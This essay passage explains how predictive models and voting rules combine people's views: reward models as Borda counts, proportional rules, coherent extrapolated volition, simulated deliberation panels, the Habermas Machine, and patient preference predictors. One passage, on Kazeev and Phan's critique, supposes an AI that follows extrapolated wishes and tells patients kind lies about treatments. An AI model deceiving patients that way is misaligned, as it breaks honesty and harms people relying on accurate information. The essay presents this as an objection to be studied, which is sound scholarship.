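A designer can check for shared errors by asking some of the voters directly and comparing their votes with the model's predictions. In the example with 10,000 people, a random sample of 400 would usually estimate the model's lean towards B to within about 1.5 percentage points, which is probably enough to detect the lean of about 2.5 points. She would need to repeat the check for different kinds of decisions, because a model can favour one side on food donations and the other on taxes.

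### The voting rule inside a reward model

Companies that train chatbots also combine people's judgements, though they don't usually describe this as voting. They fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers, then train the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores. The usual choice is a Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers answer y to answer z depends on the difference between their scores:

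Pr(y preferred to z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

This makes sense if everyone has the same tastes and sometimes makes mistakes. When people really disagree, one set of scores has to represent all of them. Halpern and colleagues show that, in an ideal case, the model then ranks answers by their Borda scores. The ideal case assumes unlimited comparisons and lets the model give each answer any score. The proof goes as follows:

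1. Let P(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z. Training looks for the scores that minimise −P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)), averaged over pairs of answers.
2. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For every answer y, this means that the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all z equals the average of P(y, z).
3. The average of P(y, z) is how often y wins against a randomly chosen answer. When every alternative is equally likely, that is its Borda score on a different scale.
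4. The average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) depends on r(y) in the same way for every answer, and it rises as r(y) rises. So an answer with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 2 to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and note that Siththaranjan and co-authors restated the result for training from human feedback.

Suppose five people rank three answers. Three rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A, as in the earlier Borda example about treatment, prevention and research. A beats each of the other answers by three votes to two, but B has the highest Borda score, with 7 points to A's 6 and C's 2.

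If we set A's reward to 0, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are about 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. These rewards imply that 58 percent of people prefer B to A, but the true figure is 40 percent.

Training can then magnify this small difference. The standard method multiplies the chatbot's original probability of giving an answer by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β controls how strongly training favours high rewards. With β = 10, training multiplies the odds of giving B instead of A by about 21.

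Whether B is the better answer depends on what the developers want. Nobody ranks B last, while two of the five people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers, and that critics think this gives bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones.

Developers can change the winner without intending to. Before training, many replace people's individual choices on each pair with the majority's choice. In the ideal case, this makes the reward model rank answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote, which puts A first. Nash learning from human feedback skips the scores and trains the chatbot to do as well as possible against any alternative in head-to-head comparisons, and it would also choose A here. So three ways of processing the same five people's opinions produce two different winners, and a developer could easily see the choice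 between them as a technical detail.

Real reward models also have to score answers that nobody has compared, so their rankings may differ from the Borda ranking, just as they can violate unanimous preferences.

### Near-copies and hidden disagreement

Under the Borda count, adding paraphrases of an option can change the winner, a weakness that matters more for chatbots than for elections. Suppose someone adds three paraphrases of A to the five people's comparisons, and everyone finds all four versions equally good. If a tie counts as half a point, each version of A now scores 13.5 and B scores 13, so A wins even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

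A chatbot can produce many versions of the same answer, so the winner may depend on how many versions of each answer it happened to write. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and co-authors, which gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. If the four versions of A share the weight of a single answer, B wins again. But someone still has to define what counts as close. It would be dangerous to treat "Take this with alcohol" and "Never take this with alcohol" as near-copies because they share most of their words.

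Pooling comparisons also hides who disagrees with whom. If half of people choose answer A and half choose B, the ideal reward model gives the answers equal scores, whether everyone is nearly indifferent or each half strongly objects to the other's choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each person makes only one comparison, even unlimited data can't distinguish the two cases. A developer therefore couldn't use these comparisons to identify and avoid answers that some people strongly object to.

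Virtual democracy keeps this information because it models each person separately. If participants later decide that the Borda count was a mistake, they can apply another rule to the same predicted rankings. A developer with only a reward model would have to go back to the original comparisons and need to know who made each one.

### Does it help to predict the best option?

A model could also skip the individual votes and predict which option would do the most good overall. Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris (2025), in *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions*, studied whether such a prediction helps when the decision-maker knows everyone's true ranking but not how strongly people feel. They measured each rule by its distortion, which is the total value of the best option divided by that of the chosen one, in the worst case.

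Suppose 400 residents rank five possible sites for a clinic. Sites 1 to 4 are each the first choice of 100 people, and everyone ranks site 5 second. Each person has one unit of value to divide among the sites. A model predicts that site 5 is best overall.

If the city chooses site 5 and the prediction is wrong, the site could be worth nothing to anyone, because everyone might care only about their first choice. If the city chooses site 1 to be safe and the prediction is right, it could miss a much better site. For example, the 100 people who rank site 1 first might value all five sites equally, at 0.2 each, while the other 300 value their first and second choices at 0.5 each. Site 1 is then worth 100 × 0.2 = 20, and site 5 is worth 100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.5 = 170, or 8.5 times as much. In the same example with ten sites, the ratio would be 41.

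Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If a rule doesn't use chance but does limit the damage from a wrong prediction, its worst-case distortion grows with the square of the number of options, even when the prediction is right. A rule that ignores the prediction and chooses the option with the most first-place votes does about as well.

Predicting how much each person values the options is more useful. With m options, a rule can reduce its distortion to roughly λm when the predictions are right, where the designer chooses λ between 1 and m. When they are wrong, its distortion can be as high as roughly m³/λ. The more the designer trusts the model, the smaller the λ they can choose. The best rule needs only the predicted value of each person's favourite option.

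The city could avoid much of this trade-off by tossing a fair coin to decide whether to follow the prediction or the best rule based only on rankings. Its expected result would then be at least half as good as that of either method. This may be acceptable for many small decisions, but a city would find it hard to defend choosing the site of its only clinic this way.

All these results describe the worst case, and a typical case could be much better. But they also assume the rankings are correct. In a virtual democracy the rankings are predictions, so the guarantees no longer hold.

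### Minorities and proportional rules

Averaging people's weights, as in the Moral Machine system, can disadvantage minorities. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a simple case with two groups whose members all agree with each other. The weights of each group form an arrow of length 1 that points in some direction, and the wider the angle between the two arrows, the more often the groups disagree. The averaged arrow lies between them, closer to the majority's. If all directions are equally likely for the difference between two options, then

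minority's share of disputes won = (angle from majority to average) / (angle from majority to minority).

For a minority of 30 percent, the formula gives these results:

| Angle between the groups | Share of all cases they dispute | Share of disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |

The minority wins less than its proportional share of 30 percent, and it does worst when the groups disagree most. It still does better than it would if people voted on each case separately, because the majority would then win every dispute.

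Voters can also manipulate averaging. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can always report false weights that cancel out the minority's influence. If both groups misreport until neither can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Following one person chosen at random for each decision would give the minority its 30 percent and leave nobody with a reason to lie, but a single person with unusual views could decide something important.

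Proportional voting rules aim for the same result while relying less on chance. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) studies groups that make a series of decisions. Roughly, if 30 percent of people agree with each other every time, they should get their way in at least 30 percent of the decisions.

One such rule, the Method of Equal Shares, gives everyone the same budget of imaginary money. Suppose ten people with one unit each make ten decisions that cost one unit each. Six people always want one option and the other four always want another. When the larger group wins, each of its members pays a sixth of a unit, so they run out of money after six wins. The other four each pay a quarter of a unit per win, so they can afford the remaining four decisions.

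Chandak and colleagues tested several proportional rules on the Moral Machine data. The data had too few answers per person to model individuals well, so they built a model for each of 197 countries and gave each country one vote. They also trained a combined model on an equal number of answers from every country. Then they generated 100 decisions on which the countries tended to disagree.

The combined model made the same choice as a simple vote among the countries 84 percent of the time. Equal amounts of training data did not give the countries proportional influence. The proportional rules spread satisfaction more evenly and raised it for the countries near the bottom. The researchers chose cases with high disagreement because the countries' predicted preferences are usually very similar, so the choice of voting rule would matter less in ordinary cases. Counting countries equally gives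 people in small countries much more influence than people in large ones.

The researchers also applied the rules to ballots from elections in California and Colorado. Proportional approval voting distributed satisfaction more equally than choosing the most popular option on each issue, with almost the same average. So a rule can protect minorities without making the population as a whole much less satisfied.

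Proportional rules don't suit every decision. A hospital shouldn't deny treatment to a few patients just because the people who favour denying it have won less than their share of earlier votes. The basic versions of these rules also give every decision equal weight, so a minority could win on several trivial issues and lose on the one that matters most to it.

When votes are predicted, a proportional rule can protect a minority only if the model identifies its members. Suppose 30 of 100 people consistently disagree with the rest, but the model predicts only ten of them correctly and assigns the other 20 to the majority. The minority will then get about one decision in ten instead of three. If the model predicts the same most likely vote for everyone with similar records, it may assign all 30 to the majority, and the minority will get no decisions.

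## Should people's views be extrapolated before or after they are combined?

Here, extrapolating a view means estimating what it would become after p. A designer can extrapolate each person's view and then combine the results, or combine people's current views and then have a model extrapolate the combined view. The order can change the outcome even if every prediction is right and everyone reasons perfectly.

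### Two votes on the same vaccine

Suppose the health charity's board is considering a new vaccine. Ana, Ben and Chloe agree that the charity should buy it if, and only if, it works and local clinics can keep it cold. Each has a view on both points, but none of them has yet worked out whether those views imply that the charity should buy it.

| | Does it work? | Can clinics keep it cold? | Conclusion |
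|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Buy |
| Ben | Yes | No | Don't buy |
| Chloe | No | Yes | Don't buy |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Don't buy |

In this example, p consists only of drawing the conclusion. If a model extrapolates each member's view and the board then votes, the charity doesn't buy the vaccine. If the board votes on the two premises and the model reasons from the results, the charity buys it.

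The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma, and in 2002 they proved that it extends beyond majority voting. No rule can guarantee consistent answers to connected questions like these if it accepts every consistent set of individual views, gives everyone equal influence, and settles every question in the same way, using only people's answers to that question.

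The conflict need not be rare. If each of the three members is equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of yes and no on the two premises, the two orders disagree in 6 cases out of 64, or about 9 percent. In a very large group the figure approaches 25 percent, which is the chance that both premises get majority support, because only about a quarter of people accept both. Real opinions are unlikely to be spread so evenly.

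Voting on the premises gives the charity reasons it can publish and apply to the next vaccine, but it overrules two members who would both refuse on reflection. If the board votes on the conclusion instead, those two prevail, but the charity can't explain its refusal, since most of the board thinks the vaccine works and most of it thinks the clinics can store it. A company faces the same choice if it asks the public to vote on principles for a chatbot to apply, because majorities might approve every principle and still reject an answer that follows from them.

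A longer p can remove the dilemma. If a trial convinced Chloe that the vaccine works, she and Ana would vote to buy it, and both orders would give the same result. Evidence is less likely to help when the premises are value judgements that thoughtful people still disagree about.

### What Yudkowsky would extrapolate

Coherent extrapolated volition extrapolates people's views before combining them. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is to have box B. This is close to Harsanyi's informed preference, but the full proposal goes much further, extrapolating what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together.

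The idea of people growing up together affects whether extrapolating or combining comes first. Yudkowsky doesn't want to model the person someone would become alone in a padded cell, because people change by dealing with one another. The AI would extrapolate individuals along with their influence on each other, and only then look for agreement. In the vaccine example, it would model the three board members arguing about the clinics before it counted anyone's verdict.

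The AI would not have to predict each person exactly. Yudkowsky imagines it being 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of people would accept some proposition. But in this proposal it also matters how strongly the rest would object, which such a total does not measure.

Coherence, in Yudkowsky's sense, is strong agreement among many extrapolated people without strong opposition. It differs from a majority vote because a weak and confused preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 percent. If each side's weight were its size multiplied by the strength of its preference, the 10 percent would have to care more than six times as much to win. Yudkowsky gives no formula, and people's choices alone can't determine that ratio, for the same reason that they can't determine the weights in Harsanyi's theorem.

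Yudkowsky uses three measures, which he calls ad hoc, to decide how far to trust an extrapolation:

- Spread is unpredictability in what a person would want. The woman who would refuse antibiotics after hearing the arguments in one order and accept them after the other has a lot of spread.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Someone is muddled if he would not want a banana once he had one, but would complain if he didn't get it.
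- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person. At a short distance she would readily agree. At a medium distance she would need long education and argument first, and at a long distance she would find the wish incomprehensible.

In another example, Fred plans to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. His real motive is hatred, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder, and calls this a medium-distance extrapolation.

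### What the AI does when wishes conflict

All three measures weaken the case for acting on a wish, but a wish to prevent something loses force more slowly than a wish to make something happen. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecake that exists.

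If the future depends on decisions people have not yet made, the AI should keep their options open. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate at all, it should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely rather than guess.

Yudkowsky's later restatement on Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives a simpler rule, under which the AI acts where most extrapolated people want the same thing and otherwise leaves them alone. For example, nearly everyone might want to avoid becoming raw material for a paperclip factory but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI would then prevent people from being used as raw material and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

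Leaving people alone works for pizza, because everyone can have a different one, but it works badly for the charity's board, which has one budget and three options in a cycle. Arbital considers a similar problem in which two people want juice and a helper can bring only one kind. The helper should look for a juice that both like. If there isn't one, it should look for a juice that one person likes and the other doesn't mind, and use a coin toss or something similar to decide who wins. For the board, the coin toss is close to the lottery that gives each programme a one-in-three chance.

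Yudkowsky also meant these rules to be temporary. He wanted the extrapolated volition of humanity to choose its own successor, which might be a constitution, a legislature or no AI at all. The extrapolated people would therefore also decide how to combine views. Later in the same 2004 text, he worried that his rules about coherence would force people to compromise even on how to stop compromising, which would make such a change too difficult.

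### Why not give each person her own wish?

An AI could avoid having to combine people's views by acting on each person's extrapolated wishes separately. Yudkowsky replies that someone would still have to decide where one person's wishes stop and another's begin, and that the programmers' mistakes about this would be permanent. Individuals acting separately have no way to rewrite the rules between them, whereas a collective procedure can decide to hand power to individuals.

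He also gives the example of infants. Parents expect their children to become adults, but a six-month-old may have no such aim. An AI that extrapolated only what was already in the child's mind might turn the child into something no adult would recognise as grown up.

This argument depends on the majority being willing to give up control when it should. Yudkowsky admits that if he turned out to be in a libertarian minority of 5 percent, he would have thrown away a chance to free humanity. He accepts the risk because he isn't sure that libertarianism is right.

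### Who gets extrapolated

Arbital would include every living human and nobody else. It gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals. Including them might be a mistake that we would regret but could not undo. Their extrapolated preferences might be very strange. And if people would care about animals on reflection, those people's extrapolated wishes would protect the animals anyway.

But the project's sponsors could use similar reasons to leave out everyone but themselves. They might also regret including others, and they could care about outsiders without giving them a vote. Arbital therefore relies on fairness and politics instead. Living people can object to being ignored, and rival groups might settle on "everyone alive" because it is a simple place to draw the line.

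A commenter on the page disputes that this line is natural. A rich person might want weights based on present influence, a traditionalist might include everyone who has ever lived, and others might add future generations. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. This is a serious objection, because extrapolation needs a list of people to start from and so can't settle who should be included. A group that starts with too short a list can add people later, but only if those already on it want to.

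### A selfish majority

Agreement among extrapolated people might be horrifying. In Arbital's example, 90 percent of humanity would endorse, even after reflection, a world in which they had rights but could create artificial people and hurt them. The suggested safeguard has several steps:

1. Extrapolate everyone, and work out what they would agree on.
2. Extrapolate only the people who contributed to the project, and let them accept or reject that result without editing it.
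3. If they reject it, extrapolate everyone again, but drop the parts of people's volitions that would ignore everyone else if they had the power to.
4. Let the extrapolated contributors accept or reject the new result. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down.

Two yes-or-no votes give the contributors far less control than writing the outcome would. But they still give one small group a veto over everyone else, and the safeguard fails if the contributors are themselves selfish. In 2004, Yudkowsky was more reluctant to let programmers intervene. He thought programmers who adjusted the procedure until it came out "right" might as well abandon it, though he would allow them to switch it off.

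Another worry is that people's extrapolated views would not agree on anything important. Arbital argues that if an extrapolation finds no agreement even on avoiding the paperclip factory, the designers have probably defined extrapolation badly. That is reasonable for such an extreme case, but applied more widely, it would let designers blame any disagreement on the method and keep revising it until they found agreement. Arbital concedes that after a dozen attempts, the version that passed would probably be the one whose flaws were best hidden. Freivogel's simulated agents agreed more after reflection but still reached different endpoints, which suggests that people's extrapolated views could agree, but only on a few things.

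### Would people today accept the result?

Yudkowsky expects that some part of any good future would shock us. He compares this to showing Americans in 1800 the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If Americans in 1800 could have vetoed that future, they would have blocked changes we now regard as progress.

A correct extrapolation could horrify people, as a faulty one would, and people may not be able to tell the two apart. Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. In an example on Arbital, ancient Greeks make this kind of check and reject a peaceful future because it has no glorious deaths in battle. But if they didn't look, a programming error could destroy them.

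The comparison with 1800 is also less reassuring than it seems. Americans lived through the changes between 1800 and 2000, argued about them and sometimes reversed them. An AI that acted on a prediction of the endpoint would skip that process and the chances it gave people to object.

### A floor that no wish can override

In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) reject both expressed and extrapolated wishes as the final standard. They would train AI systems to be competent within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. People's values could still guide the system on questions such as how to weigh economic growth against conservation, but a majority could not vote to weaken the limits.

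Kazeev and Phan object to Yudkowsky's proposal mainly because it could permit kind lies. Inflated confidence in a treatment can make patients more likely to keep taking it. If humanity would approve of such deception on reflection, an AI that followed coherent extrapolated volition would deceive patients, while an AI with the floor would refuse. Kazeev and Phan add that "knew more" and "thought faster" presuppose accuracy and competence. Developers can test for those now, with forecasting scores and measured outcomes, without extrapolating anyone's views.

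That practical advantage is real, but the case against relying on people's wishes is weaker, because most of the evidence concerns present attitudes and behaviour. For example, Kazeev and Phan cite a survey in which about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people commonly get jobs through personal connections. Someone can report or use a practice without endorsing it, and Kazeev and Phan themselves describe using connections as a rational response to bad institutions. Such evidence is a reason to prefer R(p) to E, but it doesn't show that R(p) is a bad target.

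The floor also leaves many decisions open. It would stop an AI from lying to the charity's board about the odds of a research breakthrough, but it doesn't determine the choice between research and treatment, because the measure of success depends on the goal. Kazeev and Phan accept this and leave such choices to people's values, so those values still have to be combined.

Yudkowsky's 2004 text gives a reason not to write fixed principles into the system. He guessed that if he listed ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. Kazeev and Phan answer the similar objection that the floor is a product of Western culture by pointing out that each item can be tested against something other than popular opinion. Accuracy can be checked against reality, and honesty against what the system itself represents as true. This defence works least well for lawfulness, because they measure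 it by how predictably and impartially officials apply rules, and officials can apply a cruel rule predictably.

### Training a model on recorded deliberation

Yudkowsky described a goal for a far more capable AI than any that existed in 2004. Jan Leike (2023), in *A proposal for importing society's values*, suggested a version for language models. Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, wanted a cheap way to estimate what a group of ordinary people would decide after deliberating. The proposal has four steps:

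1. Collect questions that depend on values, such as how a chatbot should respond to a request for an offensive joke.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on them, with AI assistants to brief them and answer factual questions. Record the discussions and decisions. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shape her views.
3. Fine-tune a language model to imitate each participant, given her description of herself.
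4. For a new question, have copies of the model with different backgrounds deliberate, and combine their conclusions.

Like Yudkowsky, Leike extrapolates people together and combines their views afterwards. He would use simulated panels for the millions of small questions a chatbot gets, since a real panel can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but he doesn't want them to replace real deliberation on important decisions. He imagines a button beside each answer that lets a user object and start a simulated panel, then read its discussion or even join it.

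Leike considers three ways to combine the conclusions. The simulated participants could talk until they reach a compromise, hold an ordinary vote, or use quadratic voting, in which casting v votes on a question takes v² credits from a fixed budget. Suppose 60 participants spend one credit each to support a rule, giving it 60 votes. Ten opponents who spend 49 credits each get seven votes each and win by 70 to 60. A minority can therefore prevail on what matters most to it, but it then has less say on other questions. Real voters could trade votes, but a designer can prevent simulated voters from doing so. A designer who gives everyone an equal budget still assumes that everyone's concerns deserve the same total weight.

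Leike thinks the best test, and the most expensive, is whether simulated panels reach the same decisions as real ones. The failures of simulated deliberation in the Korean and American studies are a reason for caution, but those studies didn't test this proposal because their models were prompted with personas, not fine-tuned on recorded deliberations. Leike listed simulating a change of mind as a technical difficulty, along with stereotypes and having no one to hold responsible for a bad decision.

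He also saw a deeper problem, which is that educating the simulated participants might improve their decisions but would tend to change their values too. His solution is to stay close to present people and record new deliberations as their views change. Moral progress would then go no faster than it does among humans, which he counts as a drawback but which is also a safeguard for anyone worried about extrapolating too far from people's present views.

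*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) objects to a larger role for such systems on the grounds that some parts of democracy have value apart from the decisions they produce, and that people with conflicting interests need fair and transparent procedures to settle their differences. It recommends keeping language models well away from formal democratic decisions but using them to help people find information and form political communities. This objection has little force against a button for disputing a chatbot's joke, but much more against simulated panels that help decide which medicines to approve, a kind of question that Leike expects AI systems to face.

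### Predicting agreement, then asking

Some systems use predictions to find a proposal and then let real people judge it. The best known is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented in 2024. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. One language model drafts several statements that might express common ground, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The Schulze method, a voting rule that resolves cycles by overriding the weaker majorities, picks a winner from these predicted rankings. The members then criticize the winning statement in writing, and the system uses their criticisms to draft a revised one.

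In the experiments, the 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and their views often moved closer together during the process. The researchers found similar results in an online assembly with a representative sample of the British public. The preference is modest, but even matching human mediators would be useful when they are scarce.

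The statements seem to depend on what the members write. When researchers testing a 2022 forerunner silently left some members' opinions out of the input, those members were more likely to dissent. In the Korean simulations, by contrast, debates between agents produced nearly the same results as monologues.

The Schulze method is a pairwise-majority-consistent rule, so Kahng and colleagues' result applies to it, and errors in the predicted rankings could reverse a majority. Such errors matter less here than in a virtual democracy, because the members can criticise a wrongly chosen draft before anyone acts on it.

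In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2025), Tessler, Evans and colleagues ask whether such a system could ease a tension between wide participation, serious deliberation and political equality. A machine can mediate many groups at once, so more people can take part. But people may agree to a statement only because it is vague. Ben and Chloe might both accept "The charity should do more for future patients", but the board still wouldn't know whether to pay for prevention or research.

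Generative social choice, which Sara Fish and colleagues introduced in 2023, produces a short list of statements rather than a single one, so that every sufficiently large group can recognise its view in the list. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. A language model tries to write a statement that at least 20 people will rate as highly as possible. The system assigns it to the 20 people predicted to like it most, sets them aside, and repeats this with the other 80.

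If the model writes and predicts perfectly, no group of 20 can have a strong complaint. Suppose 20 people would all have rated some other statement at 4 or more, but each got one they rate below 4. When the system first assigned a statement to any of them, all 20 were still available, so the model could have written the statement they wanted. It must therefore have written one that 20 people rate at 4 or more, and the system gave it to the 20 who liked it best. Any member of the group who received it must rate it at 4 or more, which contradicts the assumption.

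Fish and colleagues applied the method to a survey on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, and 93 of 100 participants said the five statements represented them "mostly" or "perfectly". The guarantee assumes a flawless model, so this check with people is essential evidence. A list of five views could give a board or a parliament a fair account of what people think, but someone would still have to decide what to do.

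### Bargaining instead of outvoting

A majority that still disagrees with a minority after reflection could outvote it. In 2025, Tyler John proposed combining people's values through bargaining or trade instead, an approach he called "deep democracy". The idea is attractive because people often care about different things, so each side can give up what matters little to it.

Suppose 100 people must decide how to treat farm animals and how to run everything else. Ninety of them value getting their way on animals at 0.5 points and on everything else at 9.5. The other ten disagree with them on both questions, and value getting their way on animals at 9 points and on everything else at 1.

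| | Value to each of the 90 | Value to each of the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The majority decides both questions | 10 | 0 |
| A person chosen at random decides both | 9 | 1 |
| The ten decide on animals, the 90 on the rest | 9.5 | 9 |

Both sides prefer the trade to leaving everything to a random person. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of the gains,

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

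where u is what each side gets from the deal and d is what it would get without one. Here the product is 0.5 × 8 = 4. Doubling one side's numbers doubles the product for every possible deal, so it can't change which deal wins. Bargaining therefore avoids the problem that changed the winner when Ana's utilities doubled.

It does so by giving a great deal of weight to d. If the majority would decide everything without a deal, the 90 already have 10 points and no reason to trade. A random choice gives the ten something to bargain with, but it can also reward malice. Arbital includes a 2023 note in which Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with this objection. Suppose 1 percent of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a random person decides, everyone else can expect

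0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01,

which is worse than getting nothing. They would therefore give the malicious 1 percent all the world's resources in return for a promise not to hurt them. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out a random dictator as the starting point. Using people's present power as the starting point would limit what a tiny group could demand, but it would also carry today's inequalities into the deal.

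The order also matters for bargaining. If Ben trades away his say on research before he has thought about it, he may regret the deal a year later. Extrapolating first would avoid that, but only if the model predicts how much each person would care as well as what she would choose. If it wrongly predicted that the ten people would share the majority's values, there would be nothing to trade, and the animals would lose their protection. The ten could correct the mistake only if someone showed them the result before it took effect.

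## When may a prediction replace a person's own judgement?

The case for using a prediction is strongest when a patient is unconscious. She can't state her wishes, so someone else has to decide, and any attempt to decide as she would have done involves a guess. She also can't correct the prediction if it is wrong. Incapacity is common in hospitals. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lacked the capacity to decide when doctors needed a key decision from them.

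*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) splits substituted judgement, the surrogate's usual standard, into a factual question about what the patient would choose in her present situation if she could, and a moral claim that the surrogate ought to make that choice. A model can help answer the factual question, but however accurate it is, it can't show that the surrogate ought to choose what the patient would have chosen.

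People can similarly treat a prediction as evidence or give it authority. A surrogate treats it as evidence when she uses it, along with everything else she knows, to update her estimate of what the patient would want. A hospital gives it authority if the prediction determines what the doctors do. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler described three uses that range from evidence towards authority. According to Funer and Hempeler, a prediction could be an aid to discussion, a weak default that holds unless the surrogate objects, or a strong default that holds unless there is a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values.

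### How accurate are families?

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers described situations to the patients, such as a coma after a stroke with little chance of waking, and asked whether they would want treatments like CPR. The surrogates separately predicted the patients' answers and were right about 68 percent of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen were no more accurate than the next of kin the law would appoint. Several studies found that doctors were less accurate than surrogates.

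Agreement between surrogates and patients varies widely, from 33 to 100 percent across the studies in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), with a median of 71 percent. It is also unclear whether talking about treatment makes surrogates more accurate. The 2007 article reports that it did not, but one of the dementia studies linked earlier discussion to a 29 percent increase in accuracy.

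All these figures measure agreement with patients' answers about an imagined illness, and those answers can change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in unpredictable ways. A surrogate who correctly predicted a patient's first answer could therefore still be wrong about a later one.

### From a rule of thumb to a digital twin

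Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates' predictions with those of a simple rule that used only the patient's prognosis. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if she had at least a 1 percent chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and that she would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 percent. Surrogates are usually right 68 percent of the time, and they may have done better here because many of these scenarios were easier than the rest.

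So in these scenarios, knowing the patient personally made surrogates no more accurate than a rule about Americans in general. But the two may be wrong about different patients. Suppose each is right 78 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. They will agree about 66 percent of the time, and when they agree, they will be right

0.78² / (0.78² + 0.22²) = 93 percent of the time.

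In practice, relatives and the rule probably make some of the same errors, since relatives also think about what most people would want. But unless they make all the same errors, a doctor learns more from consulting both than from consulting the rule alone.

Rid and Wendler developed the idea into the patient preference predictor. It would use a large survey to measure how treatment choices vary with characteristics such as age, education and religion, then estimate what a patient who can no longer decide for herself would choose.

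*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a predictor that learns from the patient's own words. It describes S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to continue tube feeding. A survey might show that most similar women would refuse it, but a language model fine-tuned on her emails, health records and answers to questionnaires might reveal that she was an exception. The model would also estimate how strong her preferences were and how much say she would want her family to have.

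Earp and co-authors were still working on a prototype in April 2026. The closest thing to a test uses other machine-learning methods. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want CPR if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information that health records would probably contain, and a third added details about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was 70.6 percent accurate.

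That result is modest. In the Swiss survey described earlier, about 65 percent of people wanted resuscitation. If the share was similar here, predicting "yes" for everyone would have come within six percentage points of the best model. Few of the Swiss respondents knew the odds of surviving, so a model that learns from such answers probably learns to predict E, including the false hopes behind it.

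These tests used survey answers, not decisions that patients made about their own care in hospital. According to *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025), clinicians have yet to adopt any predictor. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that a clinical test would be difficult because patients who die can't confirm the prediction, and those who recover may have changed. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity, and comparing predictions with what these people say shortly before they lose it and, where possible, after they recover.

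### An estimate and an act

Critics argue that even a correct prediction of what a patient would choose is not her own decision. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who hold that an advance directive, a document in which someone sets out the care she wants in the future, is an act and not only evidence of what she would choose.

Whether an advance directive counts as evidence or as a decision matters when it conflicts with a prediction. Suppose a woman signed a directive refusing a ventilator, and a model with a good record gives an 80 percent chance that she would now accept one. A strong enough prediction could outweigh the directive if it were only evidence of what she wants, but if it is a decision, doctors should follow it as long as it covers her situation.

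Funer and Hempeler therefore rank directives above predictions, and the predictor's defenders agree. But many patients have no directive, or have one that doesn't fit their case. The choice is then between a relative's guess and a model's, and neither is an act of the patient. The objection is a reason to prefer the relative only if the patient appointed him, because naming a surrogate is an act too. A patient could also name a predictor, and Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that people could state in their directives which of the two they want to decide for them.

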